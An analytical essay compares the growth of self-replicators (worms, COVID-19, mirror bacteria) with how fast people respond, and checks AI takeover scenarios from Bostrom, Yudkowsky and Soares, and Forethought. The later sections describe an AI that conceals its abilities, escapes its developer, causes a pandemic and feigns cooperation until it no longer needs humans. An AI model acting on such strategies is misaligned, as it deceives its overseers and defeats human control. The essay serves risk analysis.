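*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how fast an automatic defence would have to react to an earlier worm, Code Red, which infected about 360,000 computers in 2001 with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. A defence that blocked each infected computer individually had to react within 20 minutes to keep the infection below 1% for a day. A defence that recognised the worm had two hours, because it needed to identify the worm only once. For a worm that sent out attacks a hundred times faster, the limit fell to about two minutes. The study noted that human administrators couldn't routinely intervene in less than a day.

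In the simulations, a fast response also wasn't enough to contain a worm. The hundred best-connected internet providers together could block 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still infected at least 18% of the machines through the remaining paths, even if the defence reacted in less than a second. Any forest or stretch of sea floor that a worldwide defence against replicators didn't cover would weaken it in the same way.

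The Slammer worm is a poor guide to how fast a replicator could grow. It was only 376 bytes long and spread by copying itself onto existing computers. A replicator has to build each copy out of matter, which takes far more time and energy. Slammer is better evidence of how quickly people respond. Even experts with a clear signal and a simple remedy needed most of an hour, and a stock that doubles every 1,000 seconds grows about twelvefold in an hour.

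### COVID-19 in the spring of 2020

Much slower growth can also outpace a response. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, found that cases in European countries doubled about every three days before governments intervened. A measure's effect typically appeared about nine days after the measure began, long enough for three doublings at that rate, because infected people took time to develop symptoms, reach hospital and get a test result. After Britain told people with symptoms to stay at home on 13 March, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold before they began to level off.

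This delay comes on top of the time spent deciding. On 12 March, British officials knew of 590 cases and 10 deaths. The national lockdown began on 23 March, and its effects would have taken about nine more days to show. If cases had doubled every three days throughout those 20 days, they would have grown a hundredfold. Earlier voluntary measures slowed the growth somewhat, so the actual increase was smaller.

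Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people hadn't been able to grasp how soon small numbers would become very large ones. The government's advisers had also wrongly believed that cases were doubling every six or seven days, and changed their advice in mid-March 2020 when they saw that the doubling time was about three days. An error of that size halves the warning time, and early data on a new replicator could easily be just as misleading.

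The inquiry concluded that the response was "too little, too late". According to its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson dispute this figure and accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. It is less controversial that cases doubling every three days grow about fivefold in a week.

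The three episodes compare as follows.

| Case | Early doubling time | Response | Doubling times that the response took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | About an hour until many operators blocked it | 420 |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | At least a day for routine human intervention | 39 |
| COVID-19 in Europe, 2020 | 3 days | About nine days between a measure and its visible effect | 3 |

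In one respect, COVID-19 was easier to slow than free-living replicators would be. Staying at home slowed the virus everywhere at once, without anyone having to find each infected person. Cutting off supplies would do the same to nanofactories, but defenders would have to find and destroy free-living replicators place by place. On the other hand, governments hesitated in 2020 partly because lockdowns did great harm. They might agree sooner to destroy a patch of forest if convinced they would otherwise lose all of it.

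### Watching for something nobody has seen before

Since the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups have tried to get earlier warning of the next one by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. An ordinary test looks for one known virus, but sequencing reads fragments of whatever is there, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, does this with wastewater from US cities.

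The warning-time formula works for infections as well as for mass. Suppose a monitoring system detects a new virus once 1% of a city's people have caught it, and infections double every three days. If nothing slows the spread, half the city will have caught it about 17 days later (between five and six doublings). Detecting the virus at 0.1% would give 27 days. If it takes a week to get samples to a laboratory, sequence them and produce a trusted result, infections will double more than twice before the alarm.

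Making the test ten times as sensitive would therefore detect a virus like this one ten days earlier. It would detect a replicator that doubles every 1,000 seconds only 55 minutes earlier, and the week in the laboratory would use up the entire warning time. Only continuous automatic sensors of the kind Bradbury proposed could help against such a replicator.

Wastewater monitoring also depends on knowing what kind of threat to look for, though not the specific one. It works for viruses because people shed them into sewers and sequencers can read their genes. A diamond-based replicator would have no genes and would not necessarily pass through a sewer. The detection mass in the formula therefore depends on both the replicator and the monitoring system, and a system that is extremely sensitive to one threat can miss another entirely.

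### Mirror bacteria

The closest current parallel to the argument about free-living replicators is an argument about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA.

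In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Some of the scientists had been interested in making mirror cells. They argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond properly to mirror ones. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The group thought the first mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away.

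Mirror bacteria would escape several of the checks that limit algae and ordinary bacteria, but they would probably grow slowly because they couldn't use most of the sugars and amino acids that other organisms make. They would have to live on molecules that have no handedness, such as glycerol, or on sunlight and carbon dioxide.

Slow growth wouldn't necessarily make mirror bacteria easy to stop. If a mirror bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms had descendants that doubled once a week, they would reach a million tonnes after about 80 weeks. People who noticed them at one tonne would have 20 weeks before then, far longer than in any of Freitas's fast scenarios. But nobody knows how to remove an established bacterium from the world's soil and water, and if it effectively can't be done, no warning is long enough. Drugs might protect people and some farm animals, but not wild plants and animals.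 Mirror bacteria would also be hard to detect at first. Ordinary wastewater sequencing would miss them because the natural enzymes in standard genetic tests can't copy mirror DNA.

The scientists therefore concentrated on the years before the first working cell, when only a few laboratories and their funders would have to act. Freitas had done much the same in 2000. His first recommendation was an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, though he wanted computer simulations to continue.

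Much of the debate since has been about how early to stop. Mirror proteins could serve as long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, and they can't reproduce. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on such molecules, and regarded mirror life as a distant prospect. A mirror ribosome is a harder case, because it would be very useful for making those drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

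The comparison between mirror bacteria and nanotechnology is weakest on enforcement. Bradbury doubted that a ban on nanotechnology could work, because governments can't easily control small equipment made from common materials. People would give up less under a ban on mirror bacteria, since most of the benefits researchers want come from mirror molecules and don't require a living cell. A nanofactory would be enormously valuable to its owner, so the temptation to build one would be much stronger. To make mirror bacteria, somebody would only have to reproduce an ordinary bacterium in mirror image, but a molecular replicator has no existing model to copy. The lack of a model probably leaves people more time to agree on a ban, but also makes it harder to say exactly which steps the ban should forbid.

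## Checking the best-known takeover scenarios

Three scenarios recur in arguments about replicators and AI. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an AI that prepares in secret and then strikes everywhere at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long described an AI that quickly builds airborne replicators that live on sunlight and air. In the third scenario, an AI gains control of robots and factories that people have built willingly. Yudkowsky and Soares tell roughly this kind of story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Forethought has estimated how fast the machines might multiply.

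None of these authors gives every value needed for a timetable. In the table, italics mark assumptions added here and results calculated from them. The other values come from the authors.

| | Bostrom's sudden strike | Yudkowsky's airborne replicators | Robots and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stock | As little as one replicator, possibly spread worldwide; *one per square metre* | *One machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg* | *1 million tonnes of machinery* |
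| Doubling time | *1 hour* | 1 hour | About 1 year at first |
| Target mass | *1 gram of products per square metre* | Enough to black out the sky; *370 million tonnes* | *1,000 tonnes of products* |
| Time to reach the target | *50 hours* | *4 days of continuous sunlight* | *9 hours, with no growth* |
| Main limit | *Reliability of the scattered machines* | *Sunlight* | Energy |
| Warning time | Meant to be none; *about 8 hours* | *About 7 hours* | *9 hours from the change of purpose* |

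### Bostrom's covert preparation and sudden strike

Bostrom's scenario has four phases. People build an AI that can improve itself, and it becomes far more capable than they are. It then hides its abilities while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly. Replicators appear only in this last phase, as one of several possible weapons.

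Bostrom wrote that "the initial stockpile needed for global coverage could be microscopic", because a single replicator would be enough to start the process. He added that the AI might let the replicators spread around the world beforehand, at a concentration too low to detect, so that the effect would be sudden and uniform. In his example, tiny factories appear at a preset time on every square metre of the globe.

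The Earth's surface area is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. If each square metre held one of Freitas's smallest replicators, the whole stock would weigh 0.9 grams. With the shielding that Freitas gave his airborne design, it would weigh about 90 grams and still fit in a pocket. Bostrom's word "microscopic" therefore fits the single machine that starts the process.

Spreading the stock beforehand is meant to save travelling time, as in Finney's objection to Freitas. Replicators from a single site would need a month to cross the planet on the wind, and with early spreading that month passes before anyone has a reason to look. Early spreading also removes the days or weeks of warning that people elsewhere might have if the destruction began in one place.

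Bostrom's claim that nobody would detect the scattered machines also looks sound. If they drifted through the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, there would be one in every thousand cubic metres. The dust monitors that Freitas mentions need about ten particles per cubic metre, 10,000 times that concentration.

However, the machines would have to survive the wait, exposed to ultraviolet light and radiation. Each square metre would also depend on a single starter. If ten machines failed permanently for every 100 copies made, about a tenth of the starters would leave no lasting descendants, and neighbouring machines could fill the gaps. With 90 failures per 100 copies, nine-tenths of the starters would leave none, and growth would be far slower. A sudden, uniform strike therefore needs very reliable machines, which nobody could test in the open air without risking discovery.

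Early spreading also doesn't shorten the growth that follows, and Bostrom gives no doubling time. If each of Freitas's smallest machines has to multiply until it and its copies can make a gram of products, the strike takes 50 doubling times, including one to build the products. That is 14 hours if the machines double every 1,000 seconds, two days if they double every hour, and seven weeks if they double every day. The products would weigh 510 million tonnes in total, about a quarter of the steel that the world makes in a year.

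For most of that time, nobody would see anything unusual. People might start to notice when the machines reached about ten milligrams per square metre, which is as much dust as can settle outdoors in a day. The machines would then need between six and seven more doublings, plus the time to build the products. That leaves people about eight hours if the machines double hourly and eight days if they double daily. Eight days might be enough for a countermeasure that works everywhere at once, but not for one that has to clear the planet place by place.

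Bostrom also considered an AI so sure of its strength that it would ignore people. It might cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, "perhaps within days or weeks", and people would die because they had lost their habitat. The available sunlight gives a rough check on this timescale. Suppose the equipment weighs a kilogram per square metre, takes 100 MJ per kilogram to build and runs on 60 watts per square metre. A stock that started from one machine and doubled hourly would need about four days to grow enough to use all the available light, and another 19 days to finish construction. At 100 grams per square metre, the total would be six days. If the machines doubled daily, the kilogram version would take about four months, so "days or weeks" implies a doubling time of hours.

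Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the details of any scenario. He argued that a concrete plan can only set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because the superintelligence would probably find a better one. But a plan sets a lower bound only if it would work, and readers can't tell whether this one would without a doubling time. Bostrom also conceded in a note that where design and modelling can't replace experiments, an AI's advantage would depend on the laboratory equipment it could use.

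Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. As quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, Davis pointed out that brains had grown enormously before humans appeared without bringing such a gain in power. This is a reason to ask for the numbers missing from the takeover scenarios, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be weak.

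### Yudkowsky's replicators that live on sunlight and air

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 critique, titotal examines a scenario that Yudkowsky called a "lower bound" on what a superintelligent AI could do. The AI starts with ordinary laboratories and eventually builds replicators the size of bacteria. They multiply using sunlight and the elements in air, spread through the atmosphere, and act together at a preset time.

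The first replicator must have full closure, because it gets no supplies, and it must collect energy fast enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional quiz-show expert guesses that the smallest solar-powered factory able to copy itself would be at most a few micrometres wide and would copy itself in at most a few hours. Freitas's method gives 4 to 15 hours for a machine two micrometres wide to gather the energy for a copy if it uses a tenth of the light falling on it, so the guess is reasonable in strong sunlight.

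Doubling every hour is harder, because a machine of that width would have to use three times as much of the light and waste almost none of the energy. A much smaller machine could be less efficient, but it would have less room for shielding. Living things come fairly close to this speed. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It that a recently developed strain of algae doubles in just over two hours.

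The same supplement cites Freitas as having calculated that such machines could both darken the whole sky and use up all living matter within three days. This merges two of his scenarios. The airborne replicators feed on carbon in the air, which takes them another 72 days to use up, and the replicators that eat living things are a separate design. The mistake makes little difference to people, because darkness would ruin crops long before the air ran out of carbon.

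A stronger objection is that doubling every hour is slightly too slow to cause a blackout within three days. Growing from one shielded machine to 370 million tonnes takes 91 doublings, so meeting that deadline requires each doubling to take no more than about 48 minutes. At an hour each, the blackout takes nearly four days of continuous sunlight, or about eight days with nights included. People who noticed a 1% dimming would have between six and seven doublings before the blackout, or about seven hours of sunlight.

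Yudkowsky's own version doesn't need a blackout, because its replicators are themselves weapons. Freitas hoped that advanced dust monitors could detect airborne replicators at a hundred-millionth of the mass needed to black out the sky, which is still 3.7 tonnes. If a tonne were enough for a takeover, the replicators would reach that mass before they could be detected, so there would be no warning at any doubling time. Reaching a tonne would take about 62 doublings, which is under three days if each takes an hour and two months if each takes a day.

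The scenario therefore depends less on an extremely short doubling time than its supporters and critics often suppose. Daily doubling would be fast enough, provided that nobody was looking for these particular machines and no rival was within two months of building its own. The scenario depends most on the AI being able to build a working replicator quickly and secretly.

In Yudkowsky's older version, which Bostrom summarises, the AI orders custom-made biological molecules from commercial laboratories, some of which advertise delivery within 72 hours. At that speed, only two consecutive orders fit into a week. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the experiments in their book take a week, with perhaps another week to improve the results, so each round would have to take hours. At the five to ten amino acids per second that they assume, a ribosome finishes a protein of 300 amino acids within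 a minute. The slower steps are preparing the test, measuring the result and building whatever the next test needs, so the AI would have to control fast automated laboratories before it began. Their fictional AI controls some biological laboratories within months of its escape, but it doesn't begin these experiments until about three years after the escape.

### A takeover that comes before the replicators

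In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, earns and steals money, influences companies and criminals, and encourages people to build robots. It could kill nearly everyone fairly early, but it still needs people to run the mines and factories that supply its chips. It causes a pandemic that leaves most people alive and dependent on its help. Half a year later, a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots start to fill the empty jobs.

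In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable makes itself far more intelligent three years after it leaves the laboratory, and only then develops cell-sized replicators that copy themselves once an hour. By then, nobody can resist. Yudkowsky and Soares let readers choose between fusion plants that double hourly and, as a more conservative assumption, ones that double daily. They also say that the outcome would be the same if the second set of experiments took a month. They are right, because the doubling time in their story affects only how soon the Earth is used up.

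They say waste heat limits this final growth, and describe the oceans boiling away as coolant. Boiling the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Doing it in a year would require nearly six million times the world's present energy use. Reaching that level from present use would take between 22 and 23 doublings, which is less than a day if each doubling takes an hour, or about three weeks if each takes a day. The boiling would therefore last much longer than the growth.

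The robots are more important to the takeover, but the book gives no number or growth rate for them. Suppose they have to replace a tenth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, which means building 350 million robots. Forethought wrote in 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Growing from 100,000 to 350 million takes nearly 12 doublings. The story allows about two years, or two months per doubling, which is six times faster than Forethought's estimate for the first doubling.

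The scenario is more plausible if existing factories switch to making robots. At 70 kilograms each, 350 million robots would weigh about 25 million tonnes. The world's vehicle makers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year, or about 135 million tonnes if the average vehicle weighs a tonne and a half. By weight, the robots would need less than a fifth of one year's capacity. This understates the difficulty, because a robot has far more motors, sensors and chips per kilogram than a car. But the comparison shows that robots could spread much faster than robot factories could copy themselves, because people already own so much industry.

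### How a large stock makes up for slow doubling

A takeover by way of factories can succeed with a doubling time of a year because the initial stock can be enormous. A stock that is larger than the job doesn't need to grow at all, and

production time = replication time × mass of products ÷ mass of stock

Suppose a million tonnes of robots and factory equipment take a year to build their own mass. They can make 1,000 tonnes of products in a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. A kilogram of replicators that doubles every 1,000 seconds needs about six hours to reach 1,000 tonnes. The factories are more than 30,000 times slower at copying themselves, yet they take only about 50% longer because they start with enough equipment that they don't need to double. In practice they would also need time to switch to the new product, which could take weeks or months with ordinary machinery.

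People would have good reasons to build such a stock. Forethought expects AI to transform physical production in three stages: AI systems first direct human workers, then run factories full of robots, and eventually develop nanotechnology. The first stage needs no new machines. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple the output of firms, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double the workforce. It rounds the combined gain to about tenfold, or a little over three doublings. Robot factories would take more than three years to grow that much at their initial speed.

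The robots themselves would take longer. A hundred thousand humanoid robots at 70 kilograms each weigh 7,000 tonnes, so reaching a million tonnes would take just over seven doublings. That is about seven years if each doubling takes a year, or about five if the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Converting existing factories could shorten this further. The growth would happen in public, and shareholders and governments would probably welcome it.

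An AI that wanted power would therefore have little need to hide its machines. One participant in an online discussion of AI takeover pointed out that companies would gladly buy robots and automated data centres, and would help with any work the AI couldn't yet do. As robots gained a larger share of the economy, they would outbid people for land, influence and protection. To people, this might feel more like being pushed out by a powerful landlord than like a war.

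In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, members of a reading group on Bostrom's book discussed how much of this people would tolerate. One worried that an AI trading shares might end up with a large part of the world's wealth, and another replied that people would sooner close the stock markets for good. Others thought an AI that ran ships, trains and lorries would be more dangerous, because it would know how to act in the physical world. It would also be harder to switch off. Closing a stock market would hurt, but people could still eat, whereas stopping all freight would soon empty the shops. The response time for an open stock includes the time people need to accept the damage from shutting it down.

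Forethought gives takeover as one reason the speed of industrial growth matters. Many routes to takeover depend on AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster growth could bring the danger sooner. But the danger depends on who controls the machines as well as how many there are. A million tonnes of robots would not be the single stock that the formula requires if they were controlled by thousands of separate owners and ran software that no single AI could take over.

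### Whether an AI could do without human industry

Many critics argue that an AI would depend on people until it controlled such a stock. Today's robots need chips, motors, spare parts and electricity, which come from long supply chains with people at every stage. In one online debate, a critic argued that an AI that wrecked civilisation would lose the power grid within days and its machines within weeks or months. On this view, automating enough of the economy to replace people is harder than defeating them, and would take years.

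Another critic listed how long complicated products take to build even when people cooperate. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to full production, and the latest American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. A government could also freeze an AI's money or blockade any territory it controlled. The fighter and carrier examples show how long human organisations take. An AI that could think and coordinate faster might save much of that time, but it would still have to wait for construction and testing.

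The defender in the first debate replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as capable as a brilliant scientist, with a single chip, a solar panel and two robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels last for decades and don't need a grid. The critic, who had assumed the AI needed the grid, then agreed that it could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

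The speed depends on the doubling time, which neither of them gave. Suppose the AI could find 100 million usable chips, and each could run one robot. Two robots would need just under 26 doublings to reach that number. This would take about two years if each doubling took a month, and 26 years if each took a year, by which time many of the solar panels would be near the end of their rated life of 25 to 30 years. An AI that began with 1,000 robots from one factory would need only about 17 doublings, and a few early accidents would be much less likely to make it fail.

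The growth would stop when the chips ran out, unless the robots could make more by then. The defender argued that today's chip industry is complicated because it competes on cost, and that an AI with no competitors could use slower but simpler machines. This is plausible, but nobody has tried to build a complete chip supply chain that way. Some people think an AI would need thousands of chips to control a robot. At 10,000 chips per robot, 100 million chips would support only 10,000 robots, and the growth would stop after about 12 doublings.

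Another commenter suspected that robots built from car parts would be less precise than the ones that built them. If so, each generation would fail more often than the last, and the stock might eventually shrink. Nobody has tested this either, but the risk would give a cautious AI a good reason to wait until it had a reliable industry of its own.

Yudkowsky largely accepts the critics' premise. He has written that a pandemic can't replace nanotechnology in his argument, because an AI needs its own means of manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. Sable waits for the same reason. Yudkowsky and the critics disagree mainly about how long an AI would depend on people. Fast replicators could end that dependence within days of the first working machine, while ordinary robots would take years.

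Those years help people only if people use them. An AI that still needed human industry would have every reason to appear cooperative, so good behaviour then would be weak evidence about what it would do later. Its dependence would also shrink with each mine, power station and chip factory that ran without workers, and there would be no warning when the last essential one did. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on the same machines. One participant in the takeover discussion expected that by then, using a kill switch would hurt people almost as much as it hurt the AI.

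### Which combinations leave people time to act

The final table compares three doubling times with response times of a day, a month and a year, for three kinds of stock. The hidden stock must grow to a million tonnes, and people notice it at one tonne. The half-size open stock must also reach a million tonnes, but people realise its purpose has changed only at 500,000 tonnes. The full-size open stock already weighs a million tonnes, and whoever controls it wants 1,000 tonnes of products.

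The calculation assumes that nothing slows the growth, that the replication time equals the doubling time, and that the full-size stock can switch products immediately. If switching took two months, a response within a month would come in time in all three full-size cases, even if the replicators doubled every 1,000 seconds. A delay in switching products may therefore protect people more than slow doubling does.

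| Stock when people notice | Doubling time | Warning time | Response takes a day | Response takes a month | Response takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, 1 tonne | 1,000 seconds | 5.5 hours | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Hidden, 1 tonne | 1 day | 20 days | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Hidden, 1 tonne | 1 year | 20 years | In time | In time | In time |
| Open, 500,000 tonnes | 1,000 seconds | 17 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
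| Open, 500,000 tonnes | 1 day | 1 day | No margin | Too late | Too late |
| Open, 500,000 tonnes | 1 year | 1 year | In time | In time | No margin |
| Open, 1 million tonnes | 1,000 seconds | 1 second | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Open, 1 million tonnes | 1 day | 86 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Open, 1 million tonnes | 1 year | 9 hours | Too late | Too late | Too late |
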